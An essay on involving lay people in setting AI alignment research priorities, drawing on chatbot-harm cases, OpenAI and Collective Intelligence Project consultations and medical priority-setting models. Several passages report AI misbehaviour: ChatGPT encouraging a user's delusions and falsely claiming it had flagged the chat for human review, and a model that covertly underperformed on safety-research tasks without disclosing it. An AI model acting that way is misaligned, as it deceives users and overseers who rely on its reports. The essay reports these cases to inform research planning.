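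This result, compared with the thumbs-up ratings, suggests that people may reward flattery in the moment but still ask for plain speaking when they think about work they know well. A developer who wanted to reduce sycophancy might learn more from what people ask for after reflection than from their ratings.

The study's design also shows how easily researchers can overlook an occupation. Ranjit and colleagues used GPT-4o to select jobs that involve computers, and it left out some that AI is widely expected to affect, including jobs in nursing and education. The researchers noticed and put them back by hand.

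Both surveys are about what workers want from a product, so they are only indirect evidence about research priorities. Workers' knowledge probably matters most for human oversight, because many safety plans assume that someone will check what an AI system does. One Coventry juror feared that doctors would stop trusting their own judgment if a machine was almost always right, and would follow it when it was wrong. Nurses could tell researchers when they would have time to question a recommendation and which errors they would probably miss. Researchers could then plant those errors in a realistic trial. But few studies seem to ask nurses or teachers about such failures, so there is little evidence yet for this promising idea.

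### What users cannot see

Brooks could describe what ChatGPT had done to him, but he couldn't check what it told him about itself. After he realised that it had encouraged his delusions, it repeatedly told him that it had flagged the conversation for human review at OpenAI, which it had no way of doing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the logs, found the claim so convincing that he asked the company whether it was true. Brooks also could not have known that, as Adler told Nolan, OpenAI already had tools that could detect the excessive validation but had not connected them to the rest of its safety work.

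Users also can't count how many others are affected. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Human Line Project had received 350 cases when Brisson spoke to Futurism in 2026. These figures measure different things, and many of the 560,000 would presumably have been ill without a chatbot, but only a company could have produced the larger figure. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Adler's warning that companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. This is one reason outside researchers need access to company data as well as users' reports.

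Other failures may go unreported because the people affected can't detect them. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research, compared with about 16% on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and did not disclose that it had done worse. A person who received one of the safety research answers would have had nothing to compare it with.

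### Where the comparison with medicine holds

How well AI users compare with patients depends on the question:

| Alignment question | Similar question in medicine | What lay people could add |
|---|---|---|
| How can a chatbot avoid reinforcing delusions? | What side effects does a drug have? | Logs, accounts of the harm and a view of which outcomes matter |
| When will a busy worker catch an AI system's mistake? | Will nurses use a new device correctly on a ward? | Knowledge of workloads, shortcuts and likely errors |
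| How much performance should developers give up to keep a model easy to monitor? | Is a more effective treatment worth its side effects? | A judgement about the trade-off, after experts estimate it |
| Is a model hiding what it can do? | Does a laboratory test detect a virus? | Very little about the method |
| How can people supervise systems more capable than themselves? | How might a disease that nobody has yet caught behave? | Views on how much risk to accept, but no experience |

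The comparison is close for chatbot harm, where affected users have already improved the research. It is reasonable but less tested for workplaces, and it mostly fails for hidden abilities and the supervision of future systems, where the useful evidence comes from experiments on models. For trade-offs, citizens who advise a health service are a better comparison, because a juror doesn't need to have been harmed.

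Medicine has a similar limit, since AIDS activists influenced how trials were run much more than they influenced basic research. But a large part of medical research is about people who are already ill, whereas much of alignment research is about systems that nobody has built yet, so first-hand experience can guide a smaller share of alignment research.

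## What happened when AI companies asked the public

Since 2023, AI companies have asked thousands of people outside the industry for advice, mostly about how models should behave. The exercise that came closest to setting a research agenda was a wiki survey that the Collective Intelligence Project ran with OpenAI in June 2023. In it, 1,000 Americans ranked what mattered most to them in making AI safe. The organisers wanted to know which risks researchers should build evaluations for.

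### How the 2023 survey worked

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) gives practical reasons for focusing on evaluations. A company can act on a request for a particular test, researchers can add a test for each new concern, and policymakers had little information about how language models behave. The sample resembled the US population in age, gender, income and region. OpenAI agreed to be a committed audience and to attend a roundtable with some participants.

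For two weeks, participants compared statements that completed a sentence about AI safety beginning "I want to make sure". *Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012), which introduced the method, describes an earlier experiment that shows why it matters that participants can add their own statements. When researchers asked people what they valued in a job and offered five answers, nearly everyone picked one of the five, but when they offered no answers, almost 60% of people gave one that was not on the list.

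The organisers of the AI survey wrote 92 of its 136 statements, and participants wrote the other 44. By comparison, when the New York City mayor's office used the same website to ask how to make the city greener, it started with 25 ideas and residents added 464.

The organisers also removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". Removing objections to building AI makes sense if the aim is a list of evaluations, since no evaluation could satisfy them. But it means the survey can't show how many people would rather have no AI. A statement that stayed in the survey called for regulating AI like nuclear weapons and came third from last, so outright opposition might not have ranked high either.

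### What the scores mean

Each statement received a score from 0 to 100, which Salganik and Levy define as the estimated chance that a randomly chosen participant would prefer it to another statement picked at random. Suppose a survey has only three statements, A, B and C, and 80% of people prefer A to B while 54% prefer A to C. A's score is the average, 67. A score of 50 means that participants are as likely to choose the statement as the alternative.

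The 136 statements form 9,180 possible pairs, and each participant sees only some of them. Salganik and Levy's full method uses a statistical model to estimate how much each person values each statement, filling in comparisons the person never made from other people's choices. The Collective Intelligence Project describes its scores more simply, as based on the ratio of wins to losses.

These were the five highest and five lowest scores, with the statements shortened:

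| I want to make sure that... | Score |
|---|---|
| People fully understand AI systems, because overreliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern | 67 |
| There is enough regulation | 66 |
| There are controls to check facts, detect hate speech and planned violence, and refuse harmful questions | 64 |
| AI is used to help people, not hurt them | 64 |
| AI is not used for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
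| People do not get overly attached to chatbots as romantic partners or friends | 37 |
| The model "does just repeat what the person using it will agree with" | 37 |
| AI is regulated like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| AI is as free to speak as people are | 33 |
| Regulations and disclaimers go, and AI can "run wild" | 20 |

The scores measure only relative preferences. Someone who thought all 136 statements were extremely important would still have had to reject one in every pair. A score of 37 therefore means that people usually preferred the alternative, though they may still have cared about attachment.

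### What participants added

Participants wrote all of the top five statements. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 0.3%. This is good evidence that the public can improve on a list written by specialists. The Quebec trial could not test this because its participants chose from a fixed list.

The result is less useful as a guide to research. Statements added late usually collect fewer votes, so their scores are less certain and more likely to land at the top or bottom by chance. Some of the highest-scoring statements are also so broad that few people could object to them. A researcher who learns that the public wants AI to help people and not hurt them still doesn't know what to measure. The top priority for childhood cancer, effective and kinder treatments, had the same weakness.

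The winning statement also combines two concerns, so someone who wanted clearer explanations of AI but had never worried about overreliance could easily have voted for it. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories and averaged the scores, the category on understanding AI came second. The category on cognitive effects, such as losing the ability to think critically, came only 12th, although it contained just three statements. The claim that overreliance was the public's greatest concern therefore rests largely on one statement, which people may have supported because they wanted clearer explanations.

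The top three categories were oversight, understanding and governance, which are all about dealing with risks in general. Misuse and poor performance came next, followed in sixth place by the dangers of advanced AI, such as systems that take over or develop survival instincts. Advanced AI was therefore third among the 11 categories about particular risks, ahead of social and economic harm, unequal treatment and users' wellbeing. This is some evidence against the worry that lay people would neglect dangers that nobody has experienced, but it is not strong, because a category's average depends on how the organisers worded and sorted its statements.

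The low score for attachment is harder for advocates of participation to explain. Within two years, emotional dependence on chatbots was one of OpenAI's most urgent problems, and a company that followed this ranking would have worked on it almost last. Few people in June 2023 had spent months confiding in a chatbot, so most participants probably judged the idea in the abstract. The printed wording of the statement about agreeing with users seems to lack a "not". If participants saw it in that form, they were right to vote against it, and their vote doesn't show that they failed to foresee sycophancy.

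### How OpenAI answered

Six participants met OpenAI to discuss the results. The organisers chose them from people who had asked to take part, so they were probably keener than most. One said that satellite navigation had stopped people learning their way around, and that she could see ChatGPT having a similar effect on her. Another feared that governments would come to rely on AI for decisions about people's lives. One man had thought he was teaching his chatbot by talking to it, and learned only at the meeting that chatbots do not generally learn directly from their conversations with users.

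The Collective Intelligence Project then made six recommendations. The most relevant to a research agenda was to create evaluations for overreliance. For example, researchers could test whether people accept a false claim more often from a chatbot than from a person. Longer studies could check whether people who use chatbots lose skills. The other recommendations were to monitor models after release, show that companies enforce their rules on use, share data on how people use AI, explain the technology better and hold more public consultations.

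In a reply published in the same document, OpenAI agreed on the need for "more thorough evaluation and clearer articulation of the overreliance issue", but it named no study, budget or date. It had promised only to consider the results and respond, which it did, but the organisers had hoped for more. *Alignment Assemblies*, the Collective Intelligence Project's web page about its pilots, says that the results "will be used to inform model evaluations and release criteria".

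OpenAI also pointed out that it had already written about overreliance. Its *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published in March 2023, defines overreliance as excessive trust in and dependence on a model. It warns that users may miss mistakes or lose important skills, and expects the problem to grow as models improve. It also urges developers to consider how changes to a model's "style, tone, or perceived personality" could affect users. The update that made ChatGPT so flattering came two years later. Although the survey's top concern was not new to OpenAI, the ranking could still have given the company a reason to study it sooner.

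### Tests for a different kind of reliance

OpenAI later developed tests for emotional reliance, which means unhealthy attachment to a chatbot. This is different from trusting what a chatbot says, and either can occur without the other. For example, someone can trust a chatbot's tax advice without feeling attached to it. In the 2023 survey, a statement about attachment was among the five least popular.

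Attachment came up again in August 2024, in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*. Some testers had used language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together". OpenAI said it intended to study emotional reliance further, and the following year it published a large study with the MIT Media Lab.

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than 3 million conversations. They also surveyed over 4,000 users and ran a randomised trial in which 981 people used different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence, though this doesn't show that heavy use caused it. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations, so averages across all users would have hidden the problem.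 The researchers based their classifiers on published research and available data, including expert testing of GPT-4o.

This research did not immediately affect which models OpenAI released. After the failed update in spring 2025, OpenAI admitted that its pre-release checks did not yet include its work on emotional reliance. In October 2025, two years after replying to the survey, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* that it was adding emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for future models. It estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week showed signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

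OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the first scores. The August version of GPT-5 avoided prohibited responses in 50.7% of the test cases and the October version in 97.6%, as scored by an AI grader. OpenAI built the test around cases its existing models handled badly, so the 50.7% understates how well the August version did in ordinary conversations. Like DelusionEval, the test evaluates only the chatbot's replies.

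OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* confirms that the company included the test in its checks the following month. Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what this set of tests covers. Without that detail, survey participants would struggle to judge whether the tests address anything they raised.

The survey probably had little to do with these tests. Neither of OpenAI's October 2025 documents mentions it. They credit more than 170 mental health experts, and the announcement also refers to the company's earlier work. By then, users' reports of harm had put much more pressure on OpenAI than the survey had. The Collective Intelligence Project also recommended measuring whether people accept false information, stop checking other sources or lose skills, which the tests don't do.

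Ideas could still have passed between the projects without anyone recording it, because Lama Ahmad, whom OpenAI thanked for help with its grants for public input, co-wrote the study with MIT. *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the Citizens Foundation, the organisation behind the survey website, praises the ranking as something AI companies could use but does not report that OpenAI used it.

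### Rules for how models behave

Public input has had clearer effects on models' behaviour. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI system should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote to agree or disagree with statements and can add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike, which helps organisers find statements that different groups support. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it (*Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than a comparison model and performed equally well on other tasks.

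The project shows that developers can build rules from the public into a model without making it less useful. It was also alignment research, on whose values a system should follow. The public wrote the rules, but researchers had already chosen the question to study.

OpenAI paid outside teams to develop methods of this kind. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), nearly 1,000 teams applied and ten received grants of $100,000. One team used AI-assisted discussions to write policies for chatbots, and every policy that its American participants produced had more than 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, even on vaccines. However, some teams found that people recruited online were unusually optimistic about AI. Several also found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next, which is a particular problem for a research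 agenda because a project that takes years can't change direction whenever opinions do.

After the grants, OpenAI created a team called Collective Alignment to apply what it had learned. The team's job was to collect public input on "model behavior", so the company's permanent structure for public input did not cover the choice of research.

One of the ten projects did let participants set the agenda. *Recursive Public* (Devine, Krasodomski-Jones and colleagues, 2023) asked people which issues in AI governance mattered most, instead of giving them a narrow question. The team worked with the British think tank Chatham House, the Taiwanese civic group vTaiwan and the AI Objectives Institute, a research organisation. About 1,000 people took part in three groups, one international, one for young people and one in Taiwan.

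In the international group, at least 70% of voters agreed on 307 of 389 statements. They mostly agreed about digital rights, corporate power and the environment, and were more divided about geopolitics. The young people agreed much less often on a harder question, whether an AI system should adapt its answers on matters such as women's rights to local laws and customs. They reached 70% agreement on only two of 51 statements. The Taiwanese group reached that level on 43 of 75 statements about the same issue, so the difficulty depended on the group as well as the question. A company that asks the public for broad priorities may still get easy agreement that disappears when it has to choose between two projects.

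The international group also provided only a limited outside view. The organisers recruited through newsletters, social media and their own contacts. About half of the participants worked in or around AI, half lived in Britain, and roughly 65% were men. The results went to OpenAI, but no decision depended on them. Devine and colleagues contrast this with vTaiwan's usual work, whose results Taiwan's parliament can act on, and recommend connecting future discussions to decisions that matter to participants.

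### Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI did connect a later exercise, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), to a decision. About 1,000 people in 19 countries commented on behaviour covered by the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should act, without reading the document itself. OpenAI chose prompts on sensitive subjects. Each participant, for each of 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses and explained the ranking.

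The company then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses by the rules in the Model Spec. The model and the participants agreed about 80% of the time, and disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec matches the participants' views. OpenAI acknowledges that its models learn from data on human preferences, so GPT-5 may have agreed with the participants partly because of that training.

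Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The company did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. OpenAI also notes that participants judged each kind of behaviour in isolation. For instance, they could consider erotica without having to weigh it against children's safety. A research agenda consists largely of trade-offs, so this method would be a poor way to set one.

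### Public input into evaluations

The Collective Intelligence Project has since tried to make public input a regular part of how companies and governments test AI. *Democracy and AI*, the project's review of its work in 2025, describes six online dialogues with more than 10,000 people in over 70 countries. It reports that 13.7% of participants knew someone who had had a deeply concerning or reality-distorting experience with AI. This problem had ranked near the bottom in 2023, which is a good reason to repeat such exercises.

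The organisation also runs Weval, a platform where people without technical training can help create evaluations. For a test of political bias, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for judging the answers. Another evaluation, on suicide, child safety and psychotic symptoms, drew on mental health professionals and the Human Line Project, the support group for people harmed by chatbots. Creating evaluations is closer to research than voting on a chatbot's rules is, because participants help decide what counts as a failure.

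For 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project planned to work with Anthropic and Karya, an Indian organisation that pays people for data work, to test the advice AI systems give farmers. It also announced tests of whether AI systems are truthful and impartial and reason in good faith, with criteria that combine expert definitions and public deliberation. It aims for several governments and AI companies, by 2027, to routinely use public input when they decide whether to release or buy a model.

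According to the organisation, Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used the dialogues to "stress-test assumptions and shape evaluation agendas". If so, public input has already influenced some research. But the review doesn't list which evaluations these institutions added or dropped, and the organisation depends on grants and partnerships, so it has an interest in reporting its influence. The British institute's list of alignment questions for the Alignment Project, published the same year, gave the public no role.

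### Who decided what

The exercises differed in how much participants could decide and in what happened afterwards:

| Exercise | Who framed the question | What participants could do | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk ranking with OpenAI, 2023 | Collective Intelligence Project, which also wrote 92 of 136 statements | Rank and add statements; six met OpenAI | No research that anyone has traced to it |
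| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Vote on principles and propose new ones | The behaviour of one model |
| Democratic Inputs grants, 2023 | OpenAI set the theme and ten teams chose the questions | Varied by team | Methods for public input, and a new team on model behaviour |
| Recursive Public, 2023 | Participants at first, then the organisers | Raise issues and vote on them | OpenAI received the results, but no decision depended on them |
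| Model Spec exercise, 2025 | OpenAI, which chose the prompts | Rank and explain preferred responses | Some rules for model behaviour |
| Global dialogues and Weval, 2025 | Collective Intelligence Project and its partners | Discuss priorities and help to write tests | New evaluations and, by its own account, some institutions' evaluation agendas |

Participants had the most freedom in Recursive Public, where there was no set use for the results. They had much less in the Model Spec exercise, which did lead to changes. Companies may be more willing to accept advice when they control the question. The form of the advice probably matters too. A company can turn a preference about how a chatbot should answer into a written rule within weeks, but to act on a request to study overreliance, it needs researchers, money and a method that may not exist yet.

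Influence on research is also harder to see. The Model Spec was already public, so anyone can compare the versions from before and after the exercise. OpenAI had published no comparable list of the evaluations it planned to build in 2023, so nobody outside the company could have known if the survey had moved a test for overreliance from tenth place to second.

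## How lay people could take part in setting alignment priorities

The four mechanisms in the table could let the public decide how to spend research money, which none of the exercises run by AI companies have done. The mechanisms adapt methods already used in medicine and government, but no alignment funder appears to use them. The details are therefore proposals, and the figures marked "estimate" are rough guesses. The examples assume that a funder has £27 million, the total available through the Alignment Project, and reserves a tenth of it (£2.7 million) for research that lay people help to choose.

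| | Partnership | Lay votes on grants | Citizens' jury | Incident register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Affected users and families, workers who check AI systems, researchers | Eight lay members and the usual scientists | 18 people who resemble the population | Anyone may report, and a mixed panel reviews the reports |
| Question | What should researchers study about one narrow subject? | Which sound proposals deserve the money? | How much of one benefit should we give up for another? | What keeps going wrong? |
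| Timetable | 12–18 months | 3–5 weeks within a funding round | 3–4 months, with five days of meetings (estimate) | Permanent, with 60 days to answer each pattern |
| Cost | £60,000–80,000 | £20,000 a round (estimate) | £100,000 (estimate) | £300,000 a year, plus studies (estimate) |
| Power | Sets the topics for the reserved money | Picks about six projects | Makes a recommendation that the funder must answer | Obliges the funder to pay for a study or explain why not |
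| Likely failure | Priorities so broad that any project fits | Nobody has proposed what the lay members want | Experts' estimates mislead the jury | Reports follow publicity instead of harm |

### A partnership on one narrow subject

A partnership on "AI safety" would receive too many suggestions to sort. *Research priorities for shoulder surgery* describes a 2015 partnership that received more than 600 questions and took a great deal of work to finish in 18 months. Its organisers thought shoulder surgery was probably as broad a subject as a partnership could practically cover. An alignment partnership could choose a narrower subject, such as how people who check AI systems at work can tell when to rely on them.

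Medical partnerships include clinicians, who know how treatments work in practice but often have no research of their own to promote. The closest equivalent in alignment is workers who check an AI system's output, such as payroll clerks, nurses and claims handlers. Alignment probably needs a looser rule on researchers' votes than the James Lind Alliance has, because users and workers may not know what researchers can study. University researchers could vote as a separate group so that they could not outvote the others. Employees of AI companies could answer questions but not vote.

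A priority setting partnership costs little compared with the research. Drury, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the James Lind Alliance priority setting partnership*, put the average cost at £60,000 to £80,000, which is less than 0.3% of £27 million. Their own partnership, on heart defects present from birth, spent £42,000 on staff, £8,500 on two workshops, £5,500 on travel and £4,500 on paying patients and members of the public. Most of the work is sorting questions. The heart partnership's steering group took many weeks to reduce 1,060 valid questions to 108. The James Lind Alliance advises partnerships to allow 20 to 30 days for an information specialist and at least one or two days a week for a coordinator.

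The specialist's other task, checking that nobody has already answered a question, would be harder in alignment because a review can be out of date within months. A quick check with a few specialists and against expert lists, such as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, would have to be enough.

A funder short of time could run a one-day version, like the one *Sickle cell disease* describes at a 2019 conference. There, 28 delegates raised problems, grouped them, turned them into questions, and then voted as if they had a research fund to spend. The organisers sought only patients' views and did not invite medical professionals. A single day leaves no time to check the evidence, and people who attend a conference are unlikely to be typical, but the results would arrive before alignment research had changed much.

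### From a worry to a research question

People usually describe what has happened to them rather than submit research questions, so someone else has to work out what a researcher could study. *Exploring the challenge of health research priority setting in partnership* (Madden and Morley, 2016) includes an email from a carer whose husband had lived with two pressure ulcers for more than eight years. Madden replied with six possible questions, about particular dressings, posture, cushions and pain relief, and asked whether the carer wanted these answered. On the telephone, the carer said the questions were interesting but that the main thing was how to make the ulcer heal.

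The same thing could happen to the concern that came top of the 2023 survey with OpenAI, overreliance on AI systems that people don't understand. Suppose a payroll clerk tells the partnership: "The system works out everyone's pay and I sign it off. I don't know how it gets its answers, and I doubt I'd notice a mistake." Researchers could turn this into at least three questions:

| Research question | Possible experiment | Good result |
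|---|---|---|
| Do explanations help clerks catch mistakes? | Plant 20 errors in 1,000 payslips and show half of the clerks the system's explanations | Clerks with explanations catch more errors and do not reject more correct payslips |
| Can the system warn clerks when it is likely to be wrong? | Compare its warnings with the planted errors | A small number of warnings covers most of the errors |
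| Do clerks get worse at checking? | Test them without the system before they start using it and six months later | They find as many errors as before |

All three questions are reasonable, but they belong to different kinds of research. The first is about explanations, the second about monitoring and the third about people's skills. The clerk might care about only one of them. A clerk close to retirement, for example, may not mind losing a skill but may worry a good deal about approving a wrong payment next month.

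Now suppose a researcher writes, "Do explanations increase clerks' trust in the payroll system?" This sounds close to the original concern, and trust is easy to measure with a questionnaire. In the experiment, clerks catch 8 of the 20 errors with or without explanations, but those who see explanations rate their trust at 8 out of 10 instead of 6. The researcher reports a success, but the clerk is worse off, because the explanations have made people more confident without helping them find more mistakes. A lay member could spot the problem before the study started, because the clerk already signs everything and never complained of trusting the system too little.

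Lay members can only do this if they are present when the relevant decisions are made. Staley and colleagues divide the work that follows a Top 10 into three steps, which are finding out which part of a topic is still unanswered, writing a focused question, and designing a project. Many of the partnerships they studied held workshops with researchers to do this work, but few invited patients or carers. The pressure ulcer partnership did better at an earlier stage. Different people coded the same submissions, and steering group members checked a sample by comparing each original message with the question written from it.

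An alignment partnership could keep the clerk's words next to the research question at every stage, including in the published call for proposals. It could also ask lay members, "What result would please the researchers and leave your problem unsolved?" In the payroll example, that result is higher trust. Lay members could send a draft call back once, and the funder would then have to rewrite it or publish its reasons for refusing.

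Details also get lost when organisers combine similar questions. The pressure ulcer partnership's top priority was how effective repositioning is at preventing ulcers. This question combined concerns about how often to turn someone on different mattresses and about the broken sleep of carers and of partners who share the bed. A researcher who saw only the combined question could run a good trial of turning people every two hours without asking how it affected the household's sleep.

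### Lay votes on grants

The Alignment Project would be a convenient place to try lay voting. According to the AI Security Institute, its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60. If the funder in these examples spread its £27 million over 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and the reserved tenth would pay for six projects.

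Adding a couple of lay members to each panel would probably change little, as in the American breast cancer programme. It would be better for scientists to first decide which of the 101 proposals were technically sound. Eight lay members would then choose six of those to fund, using a one-page plain-language summary from each applicant. The scientists would allocate the rest of the money as they do now.

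The workload is manageable. GDIT, which recruits lay reviewers for the American defence department's medical research programmes, tells them to expect a video meeting lasting one or two days, up to eight hours a day. If eight people each spent five days reading and meeting, at £300 a day, their fees would total £12,000. The choice could also fit into the existing timetable, because UK AISI promised applicants a decision within three to five weeks of a full application.

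Many of the 60 projects are in fields such as mathematics and learning theory, where a lay member would have little basis for choosing between two proofs. The vote would work best among projects whose results users or workers would notice. Lay members also could not fund a study of payroll clerks if nobody had proposed one. They could partly remedy this by naming one missing topic for the next call. The second panels in the defence programmes have a similar role. According to CDMRP, they also discuss each programme's goals and recommend changes every year.

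### A citizens' jury on how to divide the money

A jury is most useful when researchers can describe a choice clearly but have no special authority to make it. For example, jurors could decide how to divide every £100 for alignment research between harms that AI systems already cause and the risk of losing control of more capable ones. Researchers would first explain what each extra £10 might buy, and the jurors would then choose the split.

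A funder could follow the model of the English juries on explainable AI. Two separate juries would be better than one, because the Manchester and Coventry juries disagreed about recruitment. If one jury gave future risks £30 and the other £70, the funder would learn that the result depended heavily on who served on the jury.

Even sensible jurors will divide the money badly if experts give them poor estimates, for example by exaggerating how soon a dangerous system might arrive. Researchers disagree widely about the timing, so two teams with different views should each write their own estimates, and the jurors should see both. Jurors should also be free to reject the question they are given. They might decide, for instance, that companies should pay for research on harms they already cause, and that public money should go to everything else.

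### A register of incidents

Users' reports have already led to research on chatbots and delusions, but this depended on volunteers founding a support group and on newspaper coverage. A public register would make such research depend less on chance. People could report harm that they, a relative or a colleague had suffered, and could attach chat logs. A panel of users, workers and researchers would check the reports for patterns every month.

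The funder would have to respond once similar reports reached a threshold set in advance, such as 50 from apparently unconnected people, or five involving a death or a hospital stay. It would have 60 days to commission a small study or publish its reasons for not doing so.

The first study should measure how common the problem is, because the number of reports is an unreliable measure. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and harms one in 100,000 of them each month, or 10,000 people. If 1% of those people report it, the register receives 100 reports. If a newspaper story raises the share to 3%, it receives 300, although the harm is no more common than before. The researchers would need the company's figures to tell whether the harm or the reporting had increased.

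### Questions that suit each mechanism, and questions that suit none

The register suits harms that people notice, such as a chatbot that encourages a delusion or an agent that breaks into someone's computer. The partnership suits problems that people know well but researchers have not yet defined, such as checking an AI system's work. Juries suit choices about risk and fairness, including the control of systems more capable than people, in which everyone has a stake even though nobody has experience of it. Votes on grants can help with any of these subjects once researchers have submitted proposals.

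Some questions suit none of the four. Lay people cannot usefully choose between two ways of reading a model's internal activity, or judge whether a mathematical argument about safe training is likely to succeed. They would also add little to a search for hidden abilities in a model, beyond saying which abilities would worry them most. Researchers should choose these questions, and they would keep most of the budget.

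### Rules for organisers

Organisers should wait until a funder has set money aside. Only about one in six medical priorities led to funded research, and Staley and colleagues found that holding meetings at a funder's offices, or inviting its staff to them, was not enough to influence its decisions. Some steering groups were exhausted when they finished, and their own funding ended at the same time. An alignment funder should therefore reserve the £2.7 million before the first meeting, along with enough to employ someone part-time for the following two years.

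The funder should also have to respond publicly to the priorities. The pressure ulcer partnership published 220 questions that fell outside its remit and asked people to report how they used them, but nobody had replied when Madden and Morley wrote. Two of the patients whom Staley and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding out what progress researchers had made. OpenAI did respond to the 2023 survey, but didn't name a study. For each priority, a useful response would identify the funding for it, an existing study that covers it, another funder that has agreed to take it, or the reason for refusing it.

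Lay members should stay involved until the projects are chosen, not just until the call for proposals is written. Some of the people Staley and colleagues interviewed worried that researchers would present a favourite idea as fitting a broad priority. The lay members who wrote the payroll question are well placed to judge whether a proposal would answer it.

Questions need to be narrow, and participants need to give something up when they choose. Respondents to the pressure ulcer survey rated most of the questions as more important than average. One objected to the instruction not to call everything very important: "that is difficult when they are!" *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind met the same problem with AI agents that stood in for people. The agents agreed on general policy statements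 at the first opportunity, so the researchers made them divide a budget among four priorities, and real disagreements appeared. Lay participants should likewise have a fixed sum to divide.

### Company secrets and organised groups

A panel might need information that companies will not want to publish, such as how often a monitor fails. Many decisions about priorities do not require such information. For example, a panel member can judge whether research on overreliance on AI matters without seeing a company's test results. Where a figure is essential, an independent evaluator could inspect it and give the panel a range. The company should also list publicly the subjects on which it withheld information, so that outsiders can see what the panel lacked.

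Anthis and colleagues also suggest that an AI agent that knows a person's views could take part in confidential discussions on that person's behalf. They did not test this with confidential information. The person also could not check whether the agent had argued well, because the facts under discussion would be secret.

Money is a more immediate problem. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The James Lind Alliance says a partnership should not take money directly from anyone with a commercial interest in the results. The pressure ulcer partnership turned down what Madden and Morley call "tempting offers" from companies that make wound care devices. Partnerships do not always follow this rule, however, and Drury and colleagues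 mention a heart partnership that industry helped to fund. In alignment, the government or a charity could pay for the lay exercise, and companies could still contribute to the research that followed.

Campaigners could also take over an open survey. The pressure ulcer partnership shortened its list partly by counting how often people had submitted each question, which was reasonable for a subject with few campaigners. AI has many, and some of them could submit the same question thousands of times in an afternoon. It would be safer to let anyone suggest a question, ignore how often it was submitted, and have randomly selected people vote on the questions.

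Organisers can skew a panel as much as campaigners can. Todhunter-Brown, Petkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Methods of Engaging Interest-Holders in Healthcare Evidence Syntheses*, examined 51 reviews of medical evidence that described well how they had involved patients or other interested people. In 30 of them, the organisers had invited particular people or groups instead of advertising to everyone. This can be a sensible way to find people with rare experience, but it also lets organisers pick people who agree with them. GDIT asks its lay reviewers to speak for "the entire affected community", which is impossible when members of that community want opposite things. A panel on chatbots should include both someone whom a chatbot harmed and someone who misses the old, more affectionate version.

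### People outside rich countries

Medicine offers few examples of lay involvement in poorer countries. Of 272 reviews that Todhunter-Brown and colleagues examined, 79% came from Britain, the United States, Canada or Australia. Alignment may be no better, since the Alignment Project attracted applicants from 42 countries but gave its first 60 grants to projects in eight.

Translating a survey is not enough to reach minority families. Drury and colleagues wanted to hear from South Asian and Black families in Britain, whose children are more likely to have severe heart defects. They translated their survey into six languages, put up posters in mosques and appeared on a television channel with a reported two million British viewers. Nobody completed a translated survey. Of 387 responses from patients and families, 17 came from people of Asian heritage and two from Black people. Only approaching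 families in person at clinic appointments seemed to help.

An alignment funder would similarly have to pay organisations that already work with the people it wants to hear from, such as farmers' groups in India or unions of data workers in Kenya. It could also give these participants a separate list of priorities with its own funding. The heart partnership made a separate list for adults because it expected parents of sick children to outnumber them. The adults' Top 10 included four priorities that applied only to adults, most of which might not have made a joint list. The drawback was that moving from children's to adult services, which mattered to both groups, reached neither Top 10.

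### Whether AI tools can speed up deliberation

It is hard to combine many participants, proper discussion and an equal say for everyone. Tessler and Evans (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call this a "trilemma" and ask whether AI could ease it. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) makes a more confident case for AI, arguing that once a system exists, it costs little to have it summarise another thousand contributions. If that worked, a partnership might take weeks instead of a year. Recent tests suggest that AI tools can help with the sorting but shouldn't do it unsupervised.

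*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 AI models summarised public opinions. The summaries were worse at covering the views of people who thought they were in a minority. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was up to 0.08 for a question about tariffs and about 0.02 for one about how AI changes people's lives. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by about 0.07 in overall quality. The summaries stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions. The scores came from another AI model trained on human ratings, which agreed with people only moderately well.

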